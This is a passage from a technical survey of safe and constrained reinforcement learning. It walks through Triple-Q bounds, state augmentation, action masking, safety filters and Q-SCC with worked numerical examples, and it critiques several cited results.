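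The drawback is high *regret*, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Triple-Q's regret grows at most in proportion to K^0.8, ignoring logarithms. The average loss per episode then shrinks like K^−0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes. Algorithms that estimate the transition probabilities have regret that grows like √K, so halving their average loss takes only four times as many episodes. But violations also grow like √K for the ones that Wei and colleagues list. Wei and colleagues describe Triple-Q as the first algorithm to combine zero violation with regret that grows more slowly than K, without estimating transition probabilities or using a simulator.

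### How many episodes the guarantee needs

The zero-violation guarantee holds only if K is large enough. The main condition is

K ≥ ( 16 √(S A H⁶ ι³) / δ )⁵

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ι a logarithmic factor. The *slack* δ is the amount by which some policy can stay under the budget. Take a 4 × 4 grid with four actions, episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. Setting ι to 1 for now gives

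16 × √(16 × 4 × 10⁶) / 0.1 = 1,280,000

and the fifth power of that is about 3.4 × 10³⁰. A computer that ran a million episodes per second would need about 10¹⁷ years. The real ι is 128 times a logarithm that itself contains K, and including it raises the requirement to more than 10⁶² episodes. The theorem has a second condition, K ≥ e^(1/δ), but that asks for only about 22,000.

The regret bound is no more useful at realistic scales. An agent that earns at most 1 per step can't lose more than 10 per episode, and even with ι = 1, the bound only drops below 10 per episode after about 10³⁰ episodes.

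These are worst-case numbers, and Triple-Q may work well with far fewer episodes. The proof shows that the design is sound in the limit and which features of a task make it harder. According to the formula, doubling the slack cuts the required number of episodes by a factor of 32, and halving the length of an episode cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. Although these factors are calculated rather than measured, they suggest that a designer should avoid very tight budgets and very long episodes.

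The proof covers the sum over all episodes, so some episodes can still be far over the limit. It does not show how long to train or whether the policy at the end of training is safe.

The settings in the proof don't suit a real training run either. In the same grid with a million episodes and ι = 1, the formula for the margin ε gives about 4,000 unsafe steps per episode, although an episode has only 10 steps. The queue would grow after every frame however safely the agent behaved. The multiplier would be over 250 after the first frame, and the agent would soon ignore the reward. A practitioner has to pick a much smaller margin, so the theorem no longer applies.

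### A grid world with up to three robots

Wei, Liu and Ying later adapted Triple-Q into Triple-QA, for tasks that never end, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step. Triple-QA also guarantees zero violation after enough steps. Its regret grows like K^(5/6), where K is now the number of steps, so halving the average regret per step takes 64 times as many steps.

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe Multi-Robot Planning Via Long-Run Averages*, Embaye and Daun (2026) tested Triple-QA in a grid world. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the environment from its published description. The agent earns a small reward for being close to a goal and 1 for reaching it, after which it returns to the start. Entering an obstacle cell costs 1, and the most rewarding path crosses such cells. The limit is an average cost of 0.15 per step.

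With one agent, the average reward settled at around 0.11 and the average cost at around 0.15, which matches the original results. These figures are averaged over five random seeds after 2.5 million steps. Embaye and Daun plotted running averages, so the curves cannot show whether the agent had learned one policy with a cost of 0.15 or kept switching between policies with lower and higher costs.

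They then put several agents in the same grid and raised the limit in proportion. One approach treats the whole team as a single agent, whose state is the list of everyone's positions. If one agent needs a table of 64 entries, three need 64³, or 262,144. The other approach gives each agent its own pair of tables but has all the agents share one queue, so three agents need only three times the space of one.

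With two agents, both approaches met the limit of 0.30. Agents using the joint table were far too cautious, with costs well below the limit and low reward. With separate tables, the team earned 0.213, nearly twice the reward of a single agent. Barring the agents from sharing a cell made little difference, probably because they rarely got in each other's way.

With three agents, both approaches stayed above the cost limit of 0.45, even after 100 million steps. If the agents don't block one another, three copies of the single-agent policy would have a total cost of about 0.45, so the task seems feasible and the problem is probably in the learning. Embaye and Daun did not find the cause. The joint version is formally a single-agent problem, so the zero-violation guarantee should in principle cover it, but 100 million steps may be far too few for it to apply.

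### Putting the cost so far into the state

In the two-state problem, the average met the cost limit because policies under the limit offset policies over it. If the agent instead switched between policies within each run, every long run would meet the limit on its own. To do this, the agent needs to know during the run how its cost so far compares with the limit. *State augmentation* adds that information to the state.

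One option is to add the multiplier λ to the state, as the 2021 paper *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does. The agent learns what to do for every value of λ, and λ keeps changing after training.

Suppose λ starts a run of the two-state problem at 1 and the agent updates it after every step with β = 0.1. Each step in U raises λ by 0.075, and each step in S lowers it by 0.025. Whenever λ rises above 1 the agent plays safe and λ tends to fall, and below 1 the reverse happens, so it hovers around 1. If a run ends with λ at 1.1, the agent has spent exactly one step more in U than 25% of the total, whether the run lasted a hundred steps or a million. The swings that spoiled the training process now keep each long run on budget. (The budget here is a share of all steps, not of discounted time.)

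Another option is to add the cost the agent has already incurred to the state. In a 20-step episode with a limit of five unsafe steps, an agent that has taken three with two steps left can't exceed the limit, so it is free to take risks. An agent that has taken all five with ten steps left should be as careful as possible. Without the count, both agents would see the same state and act alike.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses this count to penalise only the runs that exceed the limit, subtracting λ times each such run's total cost from its reward. An ordinary multiplier penalises every unsafe step, even in runs that stay within the limit.

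They illustrate the difference with a choice of three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes pay 8 and cost 5, while the other pays 3 and costs 3. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. With an ordinary multiplier, the agent prefers the cheap route once 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which means λ above 2.5. With the penalty on over-limit runs alone, it switches once 3 exceeds 8 − 5λ, which means λ above 1. Either way, it ends up on the cheap route 80% of the time, with an expected reward of 4. (Jiang and colleagues give the expected cost as 3.8, but 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 is 3.4.)

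The new penalty makes it easier to find a policy that meets the limit, but that policy may not be the best one. If the limit applies to the expected cost, the agent could take the high-cost routes half the time, for an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 5.5. Q-learning jumps past this policy with either kind of penalty.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always produces a policy that meets the limit in expectation. They argue that an ordinary multiplier doesn't guarantee this. As λ grows without bound, their penalty becomes a ban on any run that exceeds the limit. Their Safe DQN adapts the deep Q-network to the larger state and reduces λ by 5% whenever no recent episode exceeded the limit, so that the policy doesn't become too cautious.

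### A running count for tasks that never end

In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, applied a similar idea to tasks with a long-run average limit. They add a variable z to the state, which records the total violation so far, minus any unused budget. The agent's reward for each step becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the new count after the step. The function Φ is zero when the agent is within budget. Above zero it first rises as a quadratic and then, beyond a threshold W, as a straight line. A step that increases the violation therefore costs more when the agent is already over budget, up to a maximum price. The terms in Φ cancel from one step to the next, so over a whole run the agent loses only Φ of the final count.

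The slope of Φ replaces λ as the penalty for an unsafe step. In the two-state problem with a long-run limit of 25%, the always-safe policy spends 10% of its steps in U, so the slack is 0.15. The safe action becomes better when the penalty reaches 1. With Yu and colleagues' settings, this would happen in a run of 10,000 steps when the agent is about 7.5 unsafe steps over the limit, or less than 0.1% of the run.

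Yu and colleagues prefer this to a learned multiplier because each change in λ changes the reward, and with it all the values that the agent has estimated, which weakens the guarantees that one can prove. With z in the state, the reward function stays fixed, and a change in z only moves the agent to a different state. For the broad class of tasks they study, the best earlier guarantees for efficient algorithms allowed regret and violations to grow like T^(2/3). They prove bounds that grow like √T for both, so violations can still accumulate, but the average per step shrinks to zero.

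On a small problem with 32,000 steps and ten trials, the method had less regret and fewer violations than a recent method with a learned multiplier. Violations by two other methods grew in proportion to time. One of the two earned more reward than the best policy that obeys the limit, which is possible only by breaking the limit.

However, the method estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them instead of using Q-learning. It also requires the designer to know the rewards, the costs and the slack in advance. The method's running time is polynomial, but z needs a very fine scale. For 32,000 steps, z can take about 23 million different values.

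### Learning where the agent will go

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) compared two ways of adding a learned multiplier to deep Q-learning. Their SafeDQN (unrelated to the Safe DQN of Jiang and colleagues) replaces the table in the one-table design with a neural network and updates λ after each episode.

The main method, SafeDSR, predicts which states the agent will visit separately from the rewards and costs of those states. It uses a *successor representation*, which predicts the discounted number of future visits to each state after a given action. For the always-risky policy in the two-state problem, starting from S, the prediction is 1.9 visits to S and 8.1 to U. Weighting these visits by the rewards gives the Q-value, 1.9 × 1 + 8.1 × 2 = 18.1, and weighting them by the costs gives 1.9 × 0 + 8.1 × 1 = 8.1. If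 the designer moved the unsafe label from U to S, the cost of this policy would change to 1.9 without any new experience.

A continuous state space has too many states to count visits to each one, so SafeDSR describes each state and action by 128 learned features and predicts their discounted future total. One set of weights turns this total into expected reward, and another turns it into expected cost. The agent takes the action that maximizes expected reward minus λ times expected cost.

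The test environment is a maze of one, two or three rooms. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps at the latest, so the worst possible return is −10. Each step in a marked cost cell costs 1, and the budget is 5 per episode. Girstl and colleagues trained both methods and 11 existing algorithms for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. These are the returns and costs at the end of training, averaged over the middle half of the results:

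| Method | One room: return, cost | Two rooms: return, cost | Three rooms: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 0.3, 4.0 | 0.2, 2.8 | −2.7, 5.8 |
| SafeDQN | 0.7, 5.2 | −4.9, 3.2 | −10.0, 5.3 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.7, 0.3 | −10.0, 0.0 | −10.0, 0.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.9, 18.0 | 0.7, 36.7 | −1.0, 39.3 |

TRPO-PID and PPO-Lag are policy-gradient methods with a learned multiplier. TRPO-PID responds to the current excess and its trend as well as the accumulated total. In one room, it clearly beat SafeDSR. In the larger mazes, it kept its costs at zero by never reaching the goal, while PPO-Lag often reached the goal but went straight through the cost cells.

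Girstl and colleagues also counted how often each agent reached the goal within budget during training. In two rooms, SafeDSR did so about 2,140 times, SafeDQN about 100 times and every other method fewer than ten times. In three rooms, SafeDSR did so about 680 times and the other methods almost never did.

The paper reports that in the mazes with several rooms, only SafeDSR combined a high return with a cost below 5. But the paper's own figure for SafeDSR's cost with three rooms is 5.8. That average leaves out the most extreme seeds, and the average over all ten was 26.0, more than five times the budget. Trimming outliers makes sense for comparing learning speed, but a designer testing for safety most needs to see the worst runs.

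It is hard to tell how much of SafeDSR's advantage comes from the successor representation. Both new methods kept taking random actions 25% of the time, and Girstl and colleagues suspect that this helped the methods find ways around the cost cells. SafeDQN explored just as much but did far worse, which suggests that the representation matters. With longer training, though, SafeDQN improved a lot in two rooms. Girstl and colleagues also tuned SafeDSR for this task but ran the existing algorithms on default settings.

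The update of λ may also explain why agents got stuck. In SafeDSR and SafeDQN, λ changes by 0.001 times the difference between the episode's cost and the budget. One episode with a cost of 305 raises λ by 0.3, which makes the penalty for a step in a cost cell thirty times the usual step penalty. An episode with no cost lowers λ by only 0.005, so it takes 60 such episodes to reverse the increase. In the meantime, an agent that stays in a corner does better than one that tries to pass the cost cells and fails.

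SafeDSR can also adapt when the cost cells move. Girstl and colleagues trained it on a diamond-shaped block of cost cells and then changed the block to a large square. Retraining only the reward and cost weights was enough to shift the agent's paths away from the new cost cells. In a harder test, they swapped the safe and unsafe areas, and the agent still found a way through the area it had learned to avoid.

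The evidence for this is mostly plots of the agent's paths. Results were generally better when the network that computes the features was first trained on random observations from the whole maze. Without these observations, the agent had little data about the areas it used to avoid, and retraining the full model sometimes made its performance worse.

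## Forbidding unsafe actions while learning

A learned multiplier can keep the average cost near the budget while individual runs go far over it. For some harms, such as changing lanes into another car, even one occurrence is too many, so an expected-cost budget is the wrong kind of limit. *Action masking* removes actions judged unsafe from those the agent may choose or learn from. It needs no multiplier, so it avoids the swings between 81% and 9% in the two-state problem. But the designer has to decide which actions are unsafe, and the resulting policy depends on whether the mask is applied during training or only afterwards.

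### Masking after training and during it

The simplest approach is to train the agent with ordinary Q-learning and mask unsafe actions afterwards. In each state, the deployed agent takes the safe action with the highest Q-value. This prevents forbidden actions without retraining the agent, but *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can produce a needlessly poor policy.

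In their example, the agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path is safe and worth 2. The upper path later splits into two branches. One passes through an unsafe state and is worth 3, while the other is safe but worth only 1. Ignoring discounting, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Learned value of upper path | Learned value of lower path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
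| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | 2 | Unsafe branch, worth 3 |
| Mask after training | 3 | 2 | Safe upper branch, worth 1 |
| Mask in the update | 1 | 2 | Lower path, worth 2 |

Starting along the upper path is safe in itself, so a mask added after training leaves that action available. The agent picks it because its Q-value of 3 still includes the reward from the unsafe branch. When the path splits, the mask removes the unsafe branch, so the agent gets only 1 and can no longer go back for the 2.

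Kalweit and colleagues fix this by changing the maximum in the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{b in Safe(s′)} Q(s′, b) ]

Safe(s′) is the set of actions allowed in the next state. At the split, the only allowed branch is worth 1, so the upper path is also worth 1, and the agent goes down. Ordinary Q-learning goes wrong here for the same reason that Rainbow drank the whisky in the gridworlds. In both cases, taking the max gives a state the value of behaviour that the agent won't be able to carry out there.

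Masking unsafe actions only after training can cause an arbitrarily large loss of reward. If the unsafe branch were worth 1,000, the lower path 999 and the safe upper branch 0, an agent trained this way would earn 0 instead of 999.

If the mask is fixed, the masked problem is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions in some states, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof still applies to a look-up table as long as every state keeps at least one safe action. The best policy also takes one fixed action in each state, so the agent never has to randomise, as it might have to do to use up a budget.

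### Masks compared with infinite penalties

In this example, a designer could reach the same final policy without a mask by giving a reward of −∞ for entering an unsafe state. Kalweit and colleagues compared the two approaches on larger versions of the example, with up to ten branches that offer more reward but pass through an unsafe state. The masked agent needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one such branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

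The masked agent received the list of unsafe actions in advance. The other agent had to enter each unsafe branch to discover the penalty, so it had more to learn as the number of branches grew. The saving probably comes more from knowing the hazards beforehand than from the update itself, so a designer without such a list can't expect the same saving.

Infinite penalties are also hard to use with neural networks. Kalweit and colleagues note that these penalties make the reward signal vary so much that training can become unstable.

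### Lane changes on a simulated motorway

Kalweit and colleagues then added the masked update to a deep Q-network and trained it to change lanes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent can keep its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handles speed and the distance to the car in front. The reward is highest, at 1, when the car drives at its desired speed. A car with a desired speed of 30 m/s that is stuck at 24 m/s gets 0.8.

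The safety mask removes lane changes that a planner predicts would be unsafe, as well as any move off the road. A second mask enforces a German traffic rule that cars must keep right when there is room. A third limits the car to two lane changes in 10 seconds for passenger comfort.

The comfort mask has to look ahead, because a single lane change is harmless and only several in a row are uncomfortable. The agent learns an extra set of values, J_h(s, a), which predict the number of lane changes over the next h steps:

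J₁(s, a) = j

J_h(s, a) = j + J_{h−1}(s′, b)

Here j is 1 if the agent changes lanes now and 0 otherwise, and b is the safe action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The formulas show the targets that the estimates move towards. Each step lasts two seconds, so J₅ covers 10 seconds. The mask removes any action whose J₅ exceeds 2.

Counting over a fixed window makes the limit easier to set because it doesn't need discounting. With γ = 0.9, the discounted count is 1.9 for two lane changes in a row but 1.66 for two changes four steps apart, so no single discounted limit corresponds exactly to "two changes in 10 seconds".

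The comfort mask also makes the method harder to analyze. The predicted lane changes depend on the policy, and the policy depends on which actions the mask removes, so the set of safe actions keeps changing during training. Kalweit and colleagues give a convergence proof for policy iteration, a related method that evaluates each policy exactly before improving it, and leave further theory for later work.

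Each agent was trained ten times on the same 500,000 transitions, which a random policy had collected, and then tested in traffic with 20 to 80 vehicles. Only the masked agent obeyed all the rules at every step, and it also drove fast. Its results varied the least between runs.

They compared masking with two kinds of penalty, one subtracted from the reward and one added to the training loss. For each kind, they tried 50 random combinations of weights. The resulting agents either drove fast and broke many rules or broke few rules and drove slowly. Because the penalties were fixed, the study does not show how masking compares with a multiplier that adapts during training.

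The study is also not evidence that masking prevents more crashes than penalties do, because both penalty agents used the safety mask when choosing actions and so made no unsafe lane changes either. The violations Kalweit and colleagues counted were of the comfort and keep-right rules.

The agent masked only after training did worst, staying in its initial lane in all ten runs. Kalweit and colleagues don't explain why, but the comfort mask may be responsible. An agent trained without the mask may have learned to change lanes often. The predicted number of lane changes would then exceed two when the agent evaluated its first lane change, so the mask would block it.

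Kalweit and colleagues also trained the masked agent on recordings of real drivers on German motorways, which contained only about 20,000 transitions, around 5,000 of them with a lane change. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent did as well as the one trained in simulation, but their performance differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

### What a mask can achieve in the two-state problem

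A mask limits which actions the agent can take, but the allowed actions can still lead to unsafe states. In the two-state problem, forbidding the risky action in both states gives the always-safe policy, which still spends 9% of its discounted visits in U. Forbidding it in only one state leaves at least 32.1% of discounted visits in U, so a designer with a budget of 25% has to forbid it in both and leave most of the budget unused. A mask is a poor way to meet a budget because it removes an action completely, while the best policy would still take that action some of the time.

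Allowing a risky action can inflate the Q-value of a safe one. Without a mask, the safe action in S has a Q-value of 17.38, because the agent expects to take the risky action at every later step. When a mask forbids the risky action in both states, the safe action's Q-value is 10.90.

A stricter rule that forbids any action that might lead to U would leave the agent with no allowed actions in S, because both actions there might lead to U.

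### Safe now, but not for long

A car doing 100 km/h towards a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead will crash if it has no room to swerve, because it needs nearly 50 metres to stop, even on a dry road. But if crashing is the only unsafe state, the car is still in a safe one. A mask that removes only the actions that cause a crash on the next step would therefore let the car get into this position, and one step before the crash it would have to remove every action.

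*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines two sets of states to capture this difference. The *safe set* contains every state that does not itself break a rule. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy will, with probability 1, never break a rule. The car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set of every policy. Ten seconds earlier, it was in the feasible set of a policy that brakes in time, but not of one that keeps driving.

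In the two-state problem, S is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set. Even an agent that always takes the safe action has only a 12% chance of staying out of U for its next 20 moves.

Hao and colleagues train an agent to predict how close it is to breaking a rule. For a fixed policy in a task without randomness, the simplest version of their measure is γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps until the first violation. The measure is zero if no violation occurs. At γ = 0.9, a violation five steps ahead gives 0.59, and one 50 steps ahead gives 0.005. Errors in a learned estimate could easily hide a value that small, so the discount factor limits how early the agent can detect danger.

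Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) built a trap of this kind to test *safety filters* in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and changes any that are too dangerous. A single number x describes the system, which is safe when x is at least 1. Once x falls to 1.5, the controls stop working and the system drifts down towards the unsafe region, so between 1 and 1.5 it is still safe, but no action can stop the drift.

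Wang and colleagues compared their filter with three existing ones that account only for the immediate future. When each filter allowed the riskiest action that met its condition, the expected probability of staying safe fell to zero with all three existing filters but stayed at about 80% with the new one.

The new filter uses F, the probability that the system will stay safe over a fixed period ahead. It allows an action only if

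expected rate of change of F ≥ −α [ F − (1 − ε) ]

Here ε is the risk the designer accepts, and α (unrelated to the step size in Q-learning) sets how quickly F may fall. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, F can fall by at most 0.05 per unit of time when it is 0.95, and it cannot fall at all when it is 0.90. Near x = 1.5, F drops sharply, so the filter steers the system away before it loses control. The designer can compute F in advance, which leaves only a quick check while the system runs.

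Wang and colleagues prove that the expected value of F never falls below 1 − ε if F starts above 1 − ε and the filter can always find an action that meets the condition. This guarantee is for an average over the states the system might be in, so F can still be low in some of them.

### Learning with a filter in place

Wang and colleagues treat their filter as part of the Q-learning agent's environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the agent observes the reward and the next state. The Q-learning update doesn't change. If the filter depends only on the current state and the proposed action, the environment with the filter is still an ordinary MDP, and the usual convergence proof applies.

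In the two-state problem, suppose a filter replaces every risky action with the safe one. The agent should then record each result under the action it proposed. If it recorded results only under the action the filter carried out, the entry for "risky" would keep its starting value. If that value were high, the agent would propose the risky action forever, and the max in the update would spread the value to other entries.

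With correct records, the Q-value of "risky" in S falls from 18.10 to 10.90 because the agent now spends 9% of its discounted time in U instead of 81%, and so collects less of the higher reward there. The drop does not mean that the agent has learned badly.

Both actions are now worth 10.90 in S, because the filter makes their consequences identical. The learned values no longer favor the safe action, so if the filter is removed after training, the agent could go back to spending 81% of its visits in U. A designer who trains with such a filter therefore has to deploy it too. Masking the update has the same limitation, because the agent never learns that the forbidden actions are bad.

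### Learning which actions to forbid

A filter based on F needs a model of the system, and the lane-change study relied on a planner. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, assume that the designer has neither. Their agent learns its own mask from a *damage signal*, d, which is 1 after an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise. Alongside the Q-table, it keeps a table B that starts at zero and changes after each step:

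B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max_b B(s′, b)

If d is 0, the logarithm is 0 and adds nothing. If d is 1, the logarithm is −∞, and the entry stays at −∞ from then on. After one bad experience, the agent therefore permanently removes that action from the allowed set for the state.

The last term passes this information back to earlier states. If every action in a state has an entry of −∞, the state is a dead end, and any action that leads there also gets −∞. The agent stops an episode as soon as it reaches a known dead end, before the damage occurs. With the car and the lorry, it would first learn that every action fails just before the crash, then that it was already too late to stop one step earlier, and so on back to the last point at which the car could stop.

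Castellano and colleagues tested this on a maze in which hitting a wall is unsafe. The shortest way to the goal runs through a narrow corridor, where two of the four moves hit a wall. They compared their agent with an ordinary Q-learning agent that received a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall, and trained 1,000 copies of each. Both kinds learned to reach the goal at a similar speed. Some agents settled on a longer route around the corridor.

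Wall hits levelled off for the agents with a learned mask but kept rising for the others. Each hit removes one action in one state, so an agent with a learned mask can't hit walls more often than there are state-action pairs. The ordinary agents picked a random action 10% of the time, and it could be one with a Q-value of −∞. In the corridor, half of those random moves hit a wall, so these agents had a 5% chance of a random wall hit at every step.

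The difference between the agents therefore comes mostly from exploration. In this maze, a single wall hit puts −∞ in the ordinary agent's Q-table too, so both agents have much the same information. The ordinary agent doesn't use this information when it explores. Limiting its random choices to actions with finite Q-values, or turning exploration off after training, would remove most of the difference.

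A learned mask has two drawbacks. First, the agent has to suffer damage before it can learn to avoid it, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real motorway. Second, the method works only if some policy is completely safe. In the two-state problem, the agent would eventually reach U after taking the safe action and would rule that action out too, leaving it with no actions in S.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses a less drastic rule for robots. One neural network predicts the reward from each action, and another predicts the smallest safety margin the robot will have at any later point. The robot chooses the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted margin is above a limit, normally zero.

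Manganaris and colleagues use the smallest margin because a sum can hide a violation. If a robot's margins on four successive steps are 5, 3, −1 and 4 cm, they add up to 11 cm, even though the robot entered the forbidden area on the third step. The rules can also change as the robot completes each stage of its task. Manganaris and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on several control tasks, and they also ran it on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet. But because the mask depends on a network's prediction, a prediction error can let an unsafe action through.

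### Q-SCC and the survival rate

If no policy is completely safe, the agent can still try to stay safe for as long as possible. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, build this goal into an algorithm called Q-SCC. At each step, the agent chooses two actions at once. It uses the *regular control* to do the task at a low long-run average cost, and the *emergency control* to keep the system in the safe set. In a car, the agent might use the regular control to choose the lane and the emergency control to switch automatic braking on or off.

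(In Lin and colleagues' work, "cost" means the cost of doing the task, such as the time it takes. Safety enters only through the safe set.)

Q-SCC measures safety by the *survival rate* Λ, the probability that a system that has stayed in the safe set for a long time will stay there for one more step. Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition probability matrix after the rows and columns for unsafe states are removed.

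For example, suppose there are two safe states, A and B. From A, the system moves to A or B with probability 0.5 each. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.2, stays in B with probability 0.3 and leaves the safe set with probability 0.5. The table for the safe states is

| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Its eigenvalues solve Λ² − 0.8 Λ + 0.05 = 0, and the larger one is about 0.73. The system can't leave directly from A, but it keeps passing through B, so in the long run its chance of surviving falls by about 27% each step.

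Each safe state also has a weight e, which is proportional to its chance of long-term survival. The weights satisfy

Λ e(i) = Σⱼ p(j | i) e(j)

where the sum runs over the safe states. If e(A) = 1, then e(B) is about 0.46, so a system in B has less than half as good a chance of surviving for a long time as one in A.

### Transition probabilities for the survivors

Q-SCC uses these weights to change the transition probabilities from which the regular control learns:

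p̂(j | i) = p(j | i) e(j) / ( Λ e(i) )

The new probabilities describe only the runs that stay in the safe set indefinitely. In the example, the probability of moving from A to B is

0.5 × 0.463 / (0.732 × 1) = 0.32

instead of 0.50. Runs that enter B often leave the safe set soon afterwards, so B is rarer among the survivors. From B, the probability of going to A rises from 0.20 to 0.59, and the probability of staying in B rises from 0.30 to 0.41. These last two add up to 1, because a surviving run never leaves.

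This calculation does not help the real system survive, because the system still leaves the safe set on half of its steps from B. If it starts in A, it has about a 6% chance of lasting 10 steps and a 0.3% chance of lasting 20. A visit count based on the new probabilities would show no unsafe visits, whatever the real risk, so for a safety report the designer needs to run the policy with the original probabilities.

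In Q-SCC, only a better choice of emergency control makes the real system safer. The reweighting leaves failed runs out of the calculation, so it changes nothing when the chosen actions are completely safe. For example, if an emergency brake always took the system from B to A, the system would never leave the safe set. Λ would then be 1, both states would have the same weight, and the new probabilities would equal the original ones.

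### How Q-SCC learns

Q-SCC has to estimate all of this from experience, because it doesn't have the transition probabilities. It keeps a safety table Q(i, u, v), where i is the state, u the regular action and v the emergency action. After a move to another safe state j, the entry moves towards

max_v′ min_u′ Q(j, u′, v′) / Q₀

and after a move out of the safe set, it moves towards zero. Q₀ is one fixed entry of the table. Without this division, the values would keep shrinking along with the chance of survival. As the table converges, Q₀ itself approaches the best achievable Λ.

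The min means that the agent chooses its emergency control for the worst regular action, without assuming that the regular control will avoid danger. To avoid switching back and forth between nearly equal options, the agent changes its emergency action only if another one is better by a set margin.

Meanwhile, Q-SCC estimates Λ and the weights e for each pair of actions. It updates a second Q-table more slowly to estimate the average cost of each regular action under the reweighted probabilities. The slower updates give the safety estimates time to settle, much as the multiplier has to change more slowly than the Q-tables.

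The estimates of Λ and e for a pair of actions assume that the agent uses that pair in every state. The deployed agent usually takes different actions in different states, so these estimates don't give the survival rate of its actual policy.

Lin and colleagues prove that the safety table converges if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every pair of actions in every safe state. If every safe state also has an emergency action that keeps the agent in the safe set whatever the regular control does, the final policy never leaves that set. This guarantee holds only for the exact limit with exploration off, so it does not cover training or a policy from a finite training run.

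### GridWorld and CarGoal

Lin and colleagues tested Q-SCC on a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. The agent chooses a direction and one of two emergency modes, "Normal" or "Shield". Under Normal, it moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips or stays put. Each time it tries to move forward past an adjacent hazard, it has a 10% chance of slipping into the hazard. Shield blocks every move into a hazard, but the agent moves in the chosen direction only 60% of the time. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal.

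The second task, CarGoal, is a simplified version of a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tests. A row of hazards blocks the middle of the area, so the car has to go around them. Lin and colleagues reduced the simulation to 169 safe states and one unsafe state, and again offered Shield and Normal.

Lin and colleagues compared Q-SCC with two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, using the same 100 random seeds for each. RCRL combines a learned safety value with a multiplier, and RESPO estimates the probability of a future violation. Training lasted 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 in CarGoal. They then turned exploration off and calculated each policy's chances of reaching the goal or an unsafe state within 60 decisions.

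On both tasks, Q-SCC had no chance of entering an unsafe state. It was also more likely to reach the goal than RCRL and RESPO, which both had a high probability of a violation. The evaluation stops when an agent enters an unsafe state, so these figures don't measure how long it would have stayed there.

All three methods could use Shield, so Q-SCC's lack of violations is partly due to its learning to do so. But an agent that used Shield at every step would also have had no violations, and Lin and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. The baselines also had a different objective, which was to minimise discounted cost.

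The tests provide little evidence about the reweighting, Q-SCC's most unusual feature. Shield makes both tasks completely safe, so Λ is 1 and the reweighting has no effect once the agent has chosen Shield. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the slower update then reduces to an ordinary form of Q-learning for average cost. They also acknowledge that CarGoal breaks an assumption behind their proofs, because the agent can't reach every safe state from every other. A harder test would use a task with no perfect emergency action, where the agent has to choose between policies that all carry some risk.

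## Keeping the learned policy close to safe behaviour

A mask needs a list of unsafe actions, and an agent that has to learn the list itself suffers damage first. Sometimes a designer has no list but has an example of safe behaviour, such as a cautious controller or recordings of a careful driver. The agent can then look for more reward without moving far from the example. How well this works depends on how strongly the method holds the agent to the example and on how safe the example is.

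### A softer maximum

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) aims to train an agent without any unsafe visits. All the data come from a *reference policy* b, which the paper assumes stays within a set of safe states. This policy doesn't have to earn much reward, but it must randomise so that the agent sees the results of several actions. The designer can write it by hand for a simple task, or for a harder one train a neural network to imitate an existing controller or the actions in a dataset of safe runs.

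Ordinary Q-learning can learn from the same data because it is off-policy. But the data contain no unsafe transitions, so the agent can't tell a dangerous action from a safe one that the reference policy never took. The max in the update may then pick an untried action whose Q-value is too high, and no experience will correct that value.

Lim and colleagues discourage this with a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the action probabilities of a policy π in a state s, it is

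KL(π ‖ b) = Σₐ π(a | s) ln [ π(a | s) / b(a | s) ]

This is zero if π chooses actions with the same probabilities as the reference policy. It is infinite if π ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. In place of the highest Q-value in the next state s′, the update uses

max_π { Σₐ π(a | s′) Q(s′, a) − τ KL(π ‖ b) }

where τ is the *KL weight*. (Lim and colleagues write it λ.) The maximum has an exact solution, so the agent doesn't have to search for it:

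τ ln Σₐ b(a | s′) exp( Q(s′, a) / τ )

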